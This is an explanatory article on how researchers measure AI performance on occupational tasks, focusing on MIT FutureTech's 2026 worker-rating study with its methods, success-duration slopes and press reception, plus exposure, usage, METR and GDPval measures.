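# MIT FutureTech's 2026 worker evaluations and other measures of how well AI does job tasks

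## Four ways to measure AI on job tasks

Economists and AI researchers have built several measures of how much paid work artificial intelligence can do. Most concern large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers usually split jobs into tasks and examine each task separately. Their headline numbers still differ widely, partly because they measure different things about each task.

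One of the largest of these efforts comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group led by Neil Thompson that MIT's computer science laboratory and Initiative on the Digital Economy set up together (Murray, *How will AI automation hit*). The group's 2026 study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues), used more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. It concluded that AI is improving gradually across most text-based work, not in sudden jumps that overwhelm one group of tasks at a time.

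### O*NET and its tasks

Most of this research starts from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has 1,016 occupational titles and data on 923 of them, according to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*. The data come from ongoing surveys of workers in each occupation, plus the judgment of occupation experts in some cases.

Take project management specialists, the people who coordinate the schedule, staffing and budget of a project. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Project Management Specialists*, puts their number at 1,094,300 jobs in 2025. O*NET has about twenty tasks for them. Three of these, from O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, are:

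- "Create project status presentations for delivery to customers or project personnel."
- "Monitor costs incurred by project staff to identify budget issues."
- "Recruit or hire project personnel."

A language model might draft the first, could help with the second if someone gave it the accounts, and would struggle to do much of the third alone.

Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so similar tasks are worded differently under different job titles. To make occupations comparable, O*NET also sorts its tasks into more than 2,000 detailed work activities (such as "Develop detailed project plans"), then into 325 broader activities and 41 general ones. Occupations belong to broad job families, such as Legal or Management. Project management specialists are in Business and Financial Operations.

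According to O*NET's *Task Statements* file, a task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance to the occupation and averages at least 3.0 for importance; the rest are "supplemental". The total number of tasks changes slightly between releases, so two studies can both cover "all O*NET tasks" and report different totals. Mertens and colleagues worked from 18,786 tasks in release 29.2, while release 31.0 has 18,838.

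A task statement gives no details of the work. The one about status presentations doesn't specify how many slides the customer expects, how badly the project is going or whether the job takes twenty minutes or two days. A researcher can judge the statement as it stands, but to test an AI model on it, someone must first write a task instance, which is a concrete case with a client, figures and a deadline.

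### Why economists study tasks and not whole jobs

The same technology can replace a worker in one part of a job and help her in another. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. In his example, airport check-in machines took over seat assignment and boarding passes from gate agents, while computers helped those agents find alternate flights and issue new tickets quickly. A single judgment about the whole job would miss one of these effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later paper, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), also analyzes work by task, treating automation as capital taking over tasks that labor used to do.

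The choice of unit also makes a large difference to the results. In 2013 Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of computerisation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) allowed for the different tasks that workers do within an occupation, and found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The US figure was also 9% (OnLabor, *New OECD Study Finds Lower Job Threat from Robots*). The estimates differ because occupations that look highly automatable as a whole often contain many tasks that are hard to automate. Both estimates predate today's language models and don't show what those models can do, but the choice of unit still affects the results.

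The task approach also has limits. Even when a machine can do a task, an employer may use a person because the person is cheaper. Autor cites Nissan, which relied heavily on robots in Japan but used far fewer in India, where the robots' abilities were much the same but wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level.

The loss of a task also doesn't determine what happens to the job, so measures of AI on tasks can inform a forecast about jobs but are far from sufficient to make one. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes a comparison by Autor and Thompson of accounting clerks and inventory clerks over the past 40 years. Computers could take routine work from both. The accounting clerks kept decision-making and problem-solving, which require training, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. The inventory clerks kept counting and weighing, and their wages fell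 while their numbers rose.

### One task under four measures

Researchers mainly ask whether AI could help with a task, whether people use AI for it, whether the AI's answer is good enough, and how long a task AI can finish. The status presentation shows how much the resulting records differ.

**Exposure.** An exposure estimate is a judgment of whether AI could speed up a task, made from the task's description without anyone trying the task. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had human annotators and OpenAI's model GPT-4 label O*NET tasks by whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs. The usual threshold is a time saving of at least half.

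The presentation would get a single label. Singulariki's *Report project status, such as budget, resources, technical issues, or customer satisfaction*, a page on a website that compiles such data, lists the label E2 for a similar project manager task, reporting project status to managers. E2 means that the model alone would not halve the time the task takes, but software built around the model could. That is plausible for status reports, because much of the work is collecting numbers from other systems. The label does not indicate whether the software would replace the project manager or only help, a distinction Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not make.

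**Usage.** A usage index measures each job task's share of real conversations with an AI system. Suppose a project manager pastes in this month's milestones and asks Claude for an outline of twelve slides. A program matches the conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles, which slightly raises that task's share. The share is evidence of demand, which exposure labels don't provide, but AI doesn't necessarily do popular tasks well. The program can also choose the wrong task, since the outline would fit "report project status" almost equally well.

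Researchers can combine the two kinds of data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does this in a labor market study that uses its own usage data, O*NET, and the exposure estimates of Eloundou and colleagues. Some usage data now also include estimates of success. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, Claude succeeds at most of the tasks people give it, but less often at those that would take a human longer.

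**Worker or expert grading.** An AI model attempts the task, and a person who knows the work judges the result. The MIT study includes a version of the status presentation. The project is a nine-month software integration that is in its fifth month and three weeks late, and the customer wants the launch date unchanged. The AI must produce 10 to 12 slides for a steering committee, covering risks, budget and decision requests, and explain why one system lists the work as 65% complete and the finance department lists it as 58%. By the study's estimate, this takes a person four hours.

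Five models answered each instance, and a worker with experience in the occupation scored every answer from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means the answer is usable without edits, and the MIT researchers count that as success. This instance therefore has five scores, each of which can also be recorded as a pass or a failure. The models replied in text of at most 700 words, so the worker judged a written plan for the slides rather than a slide file.

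In GDPval, a set of OpenAI tests covering 44 occupations, graders compare the AI's work with a human professional's. For the presentation, they would record a win, a tie or a loss against a project manager's slides. A plain but correct presentation could get a 7 from the MIT raters and still lose to the project manager's.

**Timed benchmarks.** The research organisation METR gives AI models tasks for which it has estimates of how long people take, and works out the task length at which a model's success rate drops to a stated level, usually 50%. That length is the model's time horizon. Mertens and colleagues describe METR's main tasks as relatively deterministic ones from research and software engineering, such as finding a subtle bug. A steering committee presentation has no single right answer, so it would probably not be included. If it were, its result would be a pass or fail at four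 hours, used only with the results of many other tasks to calculate the model's time horizon.

The MIT study combines elements of the last two methods. Its workers also estimated how long each instance would take a person, so the researchers can plot success against task duration, much as METR does.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

Both groups fit the same kind of curve to their results. A success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, but a straight line fitted to success rates eventually leaves that range. Statisticians avoid this by converting the rates to a scale without limits, fitting a line on that scale, and converting the line back to success rates.

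The first step is to calculate the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 60% success, the odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, or three successes for every two failures. The second step is to take the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives log-odds of 0.405. A 50% success rate has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 40%, the log-odds are −0.405, as far below 0 as the log-odds at 60% are above it. At 95%, the odds are 19 and the log-odds are 2.944.

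The same change in log-odds changes the success rate by different amounts, depending on the starting rate. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds lowers a 60% success rate to about 48%, but a 95% rate only to 92%. A straight line in log-odds therefore becomes an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted as success rates, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends.

For job tasks the line is

log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(task duration)

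The logarithm of duration goes up by one whenever the task gets ten times longer, so b is the change in log-odds for a tenfold increase in length. This is the success-duration slope, and it is normally negative because longer tasks tend to go worse. Here are two invented models that both succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks:

| Task duration | Success with a slope of −1 | Success with a slope of −0.25 |
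|---|---:|---:|
| 6 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 36% | 54% |
| 100 hours | 17% | 48% |

These models would get about the same score on a test made up only of one-hour tasks. But their 50% time horizons, the task durations at which the log-odds of success reach zero, are about 2.5 hours for the first and 42 hours for the second.

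## How the MIT study turned job tasks into worker ratings

In the study by Mertens and colleagues, each rating is one worker's score for one AI answer. The first version, published in April 2026, had about 17,000 ratings, and a revision dated July 21 had 60,845. The researchers used AI models to choose the tasks and to write and check the test cases, so they relied on human judgment mainly at the end, when workers looked at a case and scored the answers.

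The number of tasks fell at each stage:

| Stage | O*NET tasks |
|---|---:|
| O*NET database, release 29.2 | 18,786 |
| GPT-4 expected a time saving of more than 10% | 11,768 |
| GPT-5 wrote enough valid task instances | 11,536 |
| Workers rated answers (July version) | more than 6,000 |

The ratings therefore cover a little over half of the tasks in the survey, and the researchers still call their findings preliminary.

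### Screening the tasks

Many O*NET tasks are mostly physical, and a text-only model can't do much for them. To find the tasks it could help with, the researchers gave every task description to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and asked it to estimate how much time a worker of average expertise would save by using a text-only model, with no loss of quality. GPT-4 chose from five bands, from "10% or less" up to "more than 75%". The researchers kept the 62.6% of tasks that were above the lowest band. These are the study's LLM-addressable tasks (LLM stands for large language model).

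The 10% threshold is well below the 50% saving that Eloundou and colleagues use to define exposure. For the 10–25% band, the researchers gave GPT-4 the example of a scientific experiment in which the model helps to document the protocol. The scientist would still do most of that task herself.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to count technology that companies could plausibly sell within the next 12 to 24 months. The screen is therefore partly a forecast, and GPT-4 had no special information about what AI companies were developing. If anything, this let in some tasks that were too hard for the models of the time, so it probably didn't inflate the success rates.

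The success rates cover only the tasks that GPT-4 classed as LLM-addressable. A 60% success rate would mean that AI succeeded on 60% of the rated answers to those tasks. The 7,018 tasks that GPT-4 screened out don't count as failures, because no model attempted them.

### Writing the task instances

GPT-5 then wrote six task instances for each remaining task. Each instance had to describe one situation in about 150 words, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker. The researchers told GPT-5 to avoid anything that read like an exam question and to use plain language for manual and vocational jobs.

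GPT-5 also checked each draft against three requirements:

- **A text-only model can produce the output.** Drafting an email passes this check, but sending one doesn't.
- **The instance contains all the necessary information.** GPT-5 rejected drafts that depended on a missing document or figure, unless a model could be expected to know it or look it up.
- **The instance represents a meaningful part of the O*NET task.** One example in the instructions is a home health aide who helps clients to bathe, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most 10% of that task.

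When a draft failed, GPT-5 wrote another, for up to ten rounds per task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still didn't have enough valid instances. That left 11,536 tasks with six instances each, or 69,216 instances in total.

As a final check, before seeing any answers, each worker had to confirm that she understood the instance and that it was realistic and representative of the task. If she found it unrealistic or unrepresentative, the researchers removed it from the survey for everyone and gave her another. They wanted ratings for only two instances per task, so the other four were spares.

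### Getting answers and scores

The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, 16 of them before 2025. The models include large commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as well as Meta's old Llama 2 and a version of Google's Gemma 3 small enough to run on a phone. An average over all 41 is a poor measure of the best models, even those available in August 2025, so the study also reports separate figures for each quarter's leading models.

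Every model got the same instructions, which included the occupation, the task and a 700-word limit. The researchers used each model's default settings and didn't tailor the instructions to any of them. Better instructions might have produced better answers, but with this approach the differences in scores come from the models rather than the prompt writer's skill.

The raters came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the platform, and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. The experience requirement ruled out 21% of the people who tried to take the survey. Data collection began on September 22, 2025.

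Each participant chose a task from a list for her occupation. The researchers didn't tell participants that AI had written the five answers they scored. These are the points on the scale that matter most:

| Score | Meaning |
|---:|---|
| 1 | Someone would have to start again from scratch |
| 7 | Usable without edits, and minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable without edits, and of average quality |
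| 9 | Usable without edits, and better than an average worker's answer |

A score of 7 or more counts as "manager acceptance" in the study's tables. Work can reach that score by being adequate, even if it is worse than what an average employee would produce. At the top of the scale, an answer slightly better than average and an outstanding one both get a 9.

The success rate depends heavily on how raters distinguish a 6 from a 7. The median score in the April data was 7, so if every worker had scored one point lower, many successes would have become failures.

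The same worker scored all five answers to an instance, so the 60,845 ratings form 12,169 sets of five. A lenient worker can raise all five scores in a set. The researchers account for this in their margins of error by assuming that one person's ratings tend to move together. But because an instance normally has only one rater, they can't tell from the scores whether a second worker would have agreed.

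### A restaurant check, scored

One of the shortest instances in the study comes from the O*NET task "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." In it, a restaurant's sales system goes down at 5:45 p.m., and a waiter has to write three checks by hand for a table of five. The estimated time is five minutes.

Tax is 8% on food and 10% on alcohol. Appetizers are half price before 6 p.m., and the manager has made the nachos free. The guests want to split the bill like this:

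- **Check A:** a burger ($14), pasta ($16), two cocktails ($11 each) and half of the calamari.
- **Check B:** salmon ($22) and the free nachos, less a $15 gift card.
- **Check C:** a beer ($6) and the other half of the calamari.

The calamari is the difficult part. It costs $12 on the menu but $6 with the happy hour discount, and it is split between two checks, so each is charged $3. The food on check A then comes to $33.00 plus $2.64 tax, and the cocktails to $22.00 plus $2.20 tax, for a total of $59.84.

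One model got this right. Another labelled the calamari as 50% off but charged $6 for it on each check, so together the guests would have paid the full menu price.

| | Failed answer | Good answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half of the calamari | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Check A | $63.08 | $59.84 |
| Check B | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| Check C | $13.08 | $9.84 |

Checks A and C are each $3.24 too high, $3 for calamari and 24 cents for tax. The rest of the failed answer is correct, including the tax rates, the gift card and the free nachos. But a waiter can't hand over a check with a wrong total, and the only way to find the mistake is to redo the arithmetic, which is most of the job. The worker who rated the answer noted that it had factual errors.

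Workers could also object to an answer for reasons other than a wrong figure. In another example, a hotel manager needs a weekend staff schedule that uses no more than 760 hours of labor. The bad answer stated that it met the limit but never added up the hours. Its shifts total 402 hours, well within the limit, but the manager would have to work that out herself. The worker found the answer confusing and noted missing steps. The good answer listed the hours for every shift and gave the correct total, 514.

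Both schedules would have passed an automatic test of the 760-hour limit. An advantage of having workers do the grading is that someone who has done the job can also notice that one schedule is hard to use.

### Removing unreliable ratings

People who answer online surveys for money sometimes click through them without reading. The researchers put four attention checks in the survey and excluded anyone who failed more than one. They also excluded people who spent very little time on the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible estimates of how long a task takes, or gave nearly the same score to everything. Finally, they kept only participants who agreed that they had enough information and context to judge the answers.

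For the July version, the researchers threw out 43% of the data they first collected, up from about 35% in April, and gathered new ratings to replace it. Exclusions on this scale suggest that much of the raw data was poor, and it is reassuring that the researchers didn't keep it. But the rule against nearly identical scores could also remove some honest raters, because five models sometimes give equally good answers.

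The order of the answers was another problem. A worker may judge the fifth answer differently from the first because she is tired or because she has four others to compare it with. The survey showed the answers in a fixed order until February 4, 2026, and the researchers randomised the order after that. About three quarters of the ratings in the April version came from the fixed-order period.

To correct the older ratings, Mertens and colleagues compared the two periods and estimated how much the fixed order had raised or lowered the scores at each position. They adjusted the older scores by that amount and checked again which ones reached 7. The correction made little difference in the April data. For a task of median length, 2.5 hours, the fitted success rate was about 60% before the correction, 57% after it, and 61% using the randomised ratings alone.

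### What the design leaves out

The study probably differs most from ordinary work in that every instance is self-contained. In the status presentation described earlier, the instance gives the budget increase, from $2.0 million to $2.1 million, and a 14-day delay caused by a vendor. A real project manager would have to get the budget figures from the finance department and the length of the delay from the vendor, and might find that the two disagree about what happened. Gathering this information can take longer than writing the slides.

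The researchers accept this point. They note that gathering the information may be difficult or expensive in practice, and that regulations sometimes restrict it. Mertens also told Murray that the success rates don't measure the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

The models also couldn't open a file, use software or ask a question, which rules out back-and-forth work such as revising a contract after each call with the client. Mertens and colleagues reply that they used only instances that workers found realistic and representative. This answers the objection only partly at best, because workers could reject a bad instance but couldn't add the parts of the job that don't fit into a written prompt.

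The length limits cause a similar problem for big tasks. One instance asks for a nine-month leadership program at a manufacturing company with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum and a plan for measuring results, on a budget of $150,000. It would take a person an estimated week. The AI was limited to 700 words, about a page and a half, so the worker could only judge an outline of the program. A good outline is useful, but most of the week would presumably go into the details.

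Because the time-saving threshold is so low, the study includes physical tasks from construction, repair, cleaning and food service. For these, the instance covers the part of the task that someone can put into text, such as a diagnosis or a work plan. GPT-5's check on how much of the task an instance represents should have removed the worst mismatches, and the workers' check may have caught others. Still, when the AI succeeds on a repair task, it has only written something useful about the repair, and someone still has to do it. The restaurant instance has a milder mismatch, because on most evenings the sales system would print the checks and no one would need to calculate them.

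GPT-5 wrote and checked the instances, and was also one of the models that answered them. A situation that GPT-5 can describe fully and clearly in 150 words may be easier for a language model than a typical request from a boss or customer, which is often vague and sometimes wrong. Workers flagged scenarios that would never happen, but a realistic instance can still be unusually clear and complete. OpenAI's models may also have a small advantage on prompts written by an OpenAI model.

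**Mistakes that raters miss.** The workers judged only the finished text. Mertens and colleagues argue that employers often assess work this way too, and that any resulting rating errors are more likely to add noise than to bias the results. Their argument about noise seems right for the restaurant check, where raters can find the wrong total. It is less convincing for a long technical answer, because raters can more easily overlook a fluent mistake than see one that isn't there. If they miss more mistakes than they wrongly report, the success rates are somewhat too high.

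The researchers could directly verify raters' work experience only for some participants in some occupations, and they relied on the survey's own checks for the rest. They found no meaningful differences between the two groups' responses, which suggests that false claims of experience weren't a serious problem, at least in the occupations where they could verify it. The six-month minimum for experience is also low for some professions. A lawyer six months into the job may accept a document that a senior colleague would send back.

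Outside a small pilot, the raters estimated each task's duration only after reading the AI answers, and nobody timed a person doing the work.

It's unclear how many of the workers realised they were grading AI. The blog post *Rising Tides*, which discusses the April version, points out that Prolific advertises itself to AI developers as a source of data, so participants may well have guessed. The style of the answers could also have revealed that AI wrote them. If so, some raters may have been harsher than they would be with a colleague and others more forgiving, and there's no obvious way to tell which effect was larger.

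Some workers are much easier to find online than others. Compared with the full set of occupations the researchers want to cover, the April sample had too much white-collar work, too little blue-collar work and too few jobs that require postgraduate education. Its median wage was $29 an hour, against a target of $33. It included only 42 sets of five ratings for construction and extraction, and eight sets for farming, fishing and forestry. Mertens and colleagues suspect that occupations that are hard to survey are also harder to automate, in which case the overall success rates are too high. The July sample is more than three times as large, which helps with the small groups, but a larger sample from the same platform can still miss the same kinds of people.

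The study received money from Open Philanthropy and from a technology company that the researchers don't name. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works on risks from advanced AI among other causes, recommended a grant of $2,911,324 over four years to MIT for research led by Thompson on trends in AI and computing and their effects. The unnamed company is the greater concern because an AI developer would benefit from high success rates, and readers can't tell whether the company makes any of the 41 models. The published details of the procedure, which include the full instructions given to GPT-4 and GPT-5, offer some protection because other researchers could use them to repeat the test with their own raters.

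## What the workers' ratings show

In the July data, workers gave 60.0% of the AI answers a score of 7 or more, so they considered three answers in five usable without edits. They rated 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's output and 27.0% better than that. An answer with a 9 counts toward all three figures. Subtracting one figure from the next gives the share at each score:

| Score | Share of answers |
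|---|---:|
| 9 (better than an average worker's) | 27.0% |
| 8 (average quality) | 22.7% |
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 10.3% |
| 6 or less (needs edits or a new start) | 40.0% |

More than four fifths of the usable answers got an 8 or a 9, so few only just passed. This partly answers the concern that the success rate depends on how raters distinguish a 6 from a 7. If every worker had scored one point lower, the rate would still have been 49.7%, though that is a large drop.

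The 60% figure covers all 41 models, including the old and small ones. Each quarter's leading models did better. They succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person 1.5 hours in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Even this group is fairly broad, since the April version counted nine models as leading in the final quarter, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 but also the cheaper GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stricter definition of leading models.

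Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, puts the most capable models at about two-thirds. All of these models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the ratings don't cover any released since.

### Success on longer tasks

The study's main equation has the form introduced earlier. With duration in minutes, the July estimate for all models together is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task duration)

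If the success rate is 60% for tasks of one length, the log-odds for tasks ten times longer are 0.405 − 0.27 = 0.135, which is a success rate of 53.4%, about 6.6 percentage points lower.

The researchers fitted the same kind of line for the two stricter quality levels and got slopes of −0.26 and −0.21. The three equations together give these success rates for tasks as long as the restaurant checks, the status presentation and the leadership program (counting a week as 40 working hours):

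| Task duration | Usable without edits | At least average quality | Better than average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 49% | 27% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

The success rates are averages for all tasks of each length, not results for the three examples. The longest task in the table takes a person 480 times as long as the shortest, but the success rate for tasks of that length is only 17 percentage points lower.

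The slope stays shallow however the researchers calculate it. It is −0.24 after they adjust for differences between raters, such as age, education and income. It shrinks to −0.17 when they compare tasks only within the same occupation, so part of the decline comes from differences between occupations rather than task length. Raters who failed one attention check produced almost the same slope as those who failed none. The slope is between −0.14 and −0.39 in about half of the job families, and in the rest it can't be distinguished from zero.

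Duration is also a poor predictor of whether any single answer will be good. By a standard measure of fit, an equation that includes duration is only about 0.5% better than one that gives every answer the same 60% chance of being good. Other factors, including differences between models and between raters, account for most of the difference between good and bad answers.

The study's design may explain some of the flatness. The blog post *Rising Tides* suggests that raters could have been tired or more generous when they graded long tasks. The 700-word limit could also flatten the slope, because an outline of a week's work is much easier to get right than the work itself. If either effect is real, the true slope for complete work would be steeper than −0.27.

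### Rising tides and crashing waves

Mertens and colleagues place AI progress on a continuum from a "crashing wave", in which capabilities jump abruptly across a narrow set of tasks, to a "rising tide", in which they improve continuously across a broad range. The slope largely determines which one an improvement resembles.

Suppose a new model can do tasks ten times as long as the old model could, at the same success rate. If the slope is −3, this adds 3 to the log-odds of success at every length. The new model then succeeds 82% of the time on tasks where the old model succeeded 18% of the time. Success rates on much shorter tasks were already near 100%, and those on much longer tasks are still near zero, so the change is concentrated on tasks in between, and people who do those tasks would have had little warning.

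With a slope of −0.27, the same tenfold gain adds only 0.27 to the log-odds. A task at 47% goes to 53%, and tasks of other lengths improve by similar amounts. In an interview with Murray, Mertens compared this to a tide rising around everyone on a beach, rather than a wave that knocks over a few people.

Gradual improvement can still be fast. The researchers estimate that the leading models' failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They warn that gradual change doesn't protect workers by itself, but they think it gives workers and governments more time to see what is coming.

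This argument is about averages, which can hide sudden changes in individual tasks. Thompson points out that a two-thirds success rate could mean that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at any given task only some of the time. In the first case, the average could rise smoothly while individual tasks switch from failure to success as new models come out, and a worker whose main task had just switched would experience the change as a wave.

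The ratings can't rule this out, because only five models answered each instance and normally one person scored their answers. The ratings are more informative about large groups of tasks. On tasks that both older and newer models attempted, AI performance improved by similar amounts in most job families. The tide is a fair description at that level, at least up to August 2025.

### Larger models and newer models

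With 41 models, the researchers could also separate the effect of a model's size from that of its release date. They counted a model as large if it has more than 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), though some of the sizes are estimates.

Large models did better at every length, but their slope is steeper, at −0.32 against −0.23 for small models. Their lead therefore shrinks as tasks get longer. Models released in 2025 and models released before then have almost the same slope, −0.27 and −0.28. The newer ones are simply better by about the same amount of log-odds throughout. The July equations give these leads, in percentage points:

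| Task duration | Large models over small | Newer models over older |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 hours | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 9.4 |

The newer models' lead grows slightly in percentage points because success rates on long tasks are closer to 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest.

Newer models may tend to be larger, which could make the effects of release date and size hard to separate. When the researchers estimated both effects at once, the pattern remained, and it was similar at the stricter quality levels.

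Mertens and colleagues suggest that AI performance is harder to improve on long tasks than on short ones. Increasing model size alone seems to help mainly with short tasks, so other changes between 2023 and 2025 must account for much of the improvement on long ones. Release date reflects many changes, including training data and methods, and we can't tell from the ratings which of them mattered. The comparison by release date is more relevant to the question of waves and tides, because workers will face whatever models come next, not just bigger versions of today's.

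### What changed between April and July

| | April version | July version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks with ratings | more than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Overall success rate | 60% | 60.0% |
| Success-duration slope | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Leading models, spring 2024 to summer 2025 | 50% to 65% on 3–4-hour tasks | 60% to over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Yearly gain in percentage points | 8–11 | 7.9–10 |
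| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The overall success rate held despite the larger sample and the stricter exclusions. The contrast between larger and newer models held too.

The slope is flatter in the July data than in the April data, probably because of the order in which workers saw the answers. In the July data, the slope is −0.36 for ratings from the fixed-order period and −0.24 for ratings with a random order. Fixed-order ratings made up most of the April data but only about a fifth of the July data, so the overall slope moved toward −0.24. Random order is the better method, which is a reason to prefer the July estimate.

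The gains for the leading models are hard to compare directly because they refer to tasks of different lengths. For three-hour tasks, the July equation gives success rates of about 58% in spring 2024 and 69% in summer 2025. The April figure for spring 2024 was 50%. With the new data, the estimate for the 2024 models is higher and the gain since then is somewhat smaller. New raters, a different mix of occupations and the stricter exclusions could each have contributed.

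The same revision has a far larger effect on the time horizon. In the April figures, the leading models of spring 2024 had a 50% horizon of three hours. In the July figures, those models succeed on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks, and the slope for leading models alone is −0.308. At that slope, success doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take about 31 hours, so an increase of eight points in the success rate made the horizon about ten times longer. When the line is this flat, small changes in the success rate greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%, which makes the success rate at a fixed task length a much more reliable measure.

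Doubling times have a similar weakness. The doubling time is how long it takes before new models can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate. In the July equation for the leading models, each year of progress adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success, while doubling a task's length subtracts 0.093 (0.308 × log₁₀ 2). Dividing 0.093 by 0.411 gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, or 2.7 months.

When the slope is flatter, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by less, so the doubling time gets shorter even if success rates improve no faster. The fall from 3.8 to 2.7 months is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is faster than the April version suggested, especially as the yearly gain in success rates hardly changed. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates for this reason.

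The July figures were still current in late 2026. *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), an October interview with Thompson, links to the July paper, and Thompson cited the same 60,000 ratings on November 20.

### How the press read the study

Much of the press coverage appeared in early April and used the first version. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* presents the research as showing that AI won't replace workers en masse. The ratings can't show that, because they cover separate tasks and don't measure what employers will do. Axios also reported the rise from 50% to 65% as a share of text-based tasks in general, without mentioning that it applied to tasks of three to four hours. It described the study as a test in real-world settings, although GPT-5 wrote the task instances and nobody used the answers at work.

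In the July data, only about one answer in ten got the score labeled "minimally sufficient", and almost half scored higher. A Fortune (2026) headline, however, described the models' work as mostly just "minimally sufficient", and the reporter compared it to that of a disenchanted intern.

Fortune also reported that AI's chance of earning a 9 stayed below 50% regardless of how much time the model had, but the durations in the study are the time a person would need. Fortune concluded that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at work that requires several steps, creativity or precision. But an answer rated below 9 can still be as good as what most employers get now.

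Other coverage emphasised slowness. In another Fortune article, which MIT News excerpts, Nick Lichtenberg wrote of a "slow, rising flood" that was also accelerating. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) reproduces ZDNET's description of a slower shift that gives workers more time. "Gradual" would be more accurate, because a gain of 8 to 10 percentage points a year isn't slow. The group's own publicity encouraged the comparison with sudden disruption. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) calls crashing waves "the exception, not the rule" and contrasts the result with METR's.

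Both hopeful and worried readers could mistake a good enough text answer for a finished job. *Rising Tides* gives the example of a legal brief that a rater considers minimally sufficient. If a lawyer has to verify every such brief before using it, the checking may use up the time the AI saved. Thompson largely accepts this point and writes that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

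How much this matters depends on how long the checking takes. For the restaurant checks, it takes almost as long as the task. But suppose a project manager can judge a draft status presentation in half an hour, and needs four hours to write her own if the draft is unusable. At a 60% success rate, she spends 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1 hours on average, about half the usual time. AI that fails 40% of the time can still be worth using on long tasks if someone competent can recognise a failure quickly.

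Mertens and colleagues state that they measure what AI can do, not how far employers have adopted it. They also cite cost as a reason a high success rate may not lead to automation. Thompson illustrates this with the group's earlier computer vision research, which covered about 1,000 visual tasks. At the costs of the time, firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for such work. A large bread factory could justify a camera system that checks for spoiled ingredients, but a corner bakery couldn't, even though the technology would work equally well in both.

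Language models are much cheaper to start using because a firm can pay for each use instead of building its own system. The small bakery could afford one now, but it would still have to pay someone to check the answers and redo the work the model gets wrong.

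## GDPval: professionals compare AI work with a colleague's

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Its graders choose between the AI's work and a human professional's, which the MIT raters didn't do. The models can also produce files such as spreadsheets and slides, while the MIT study allowed only text.

### How OpenAI chose the occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. Then they took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, except retail, where they took four. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

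The researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-4o classify each O*NET task as manual or "digital/knowledge work". An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital/knowledge work. The definition was generous enough to include counter and rental clerks, who scored 64%, partly because GPT-4o counted answering the telephone and explaining rental fees as digital. Registered nurses scored 81%. GDPval leaves out physical work, so its nursing tasks cover only the parts of the job that can be done on a computer.

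The method also gives some small occupations as much weight as much larger ones. Concierges, who qualified through the real estate sector, earn a total of $1.8 billion a year, compared with $323 billion for registered nurses. Yet both occupations have the same number of tasks and count equally in the overall score. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that AI could produce half of GDP, or even half of the output of these 44 occupations.

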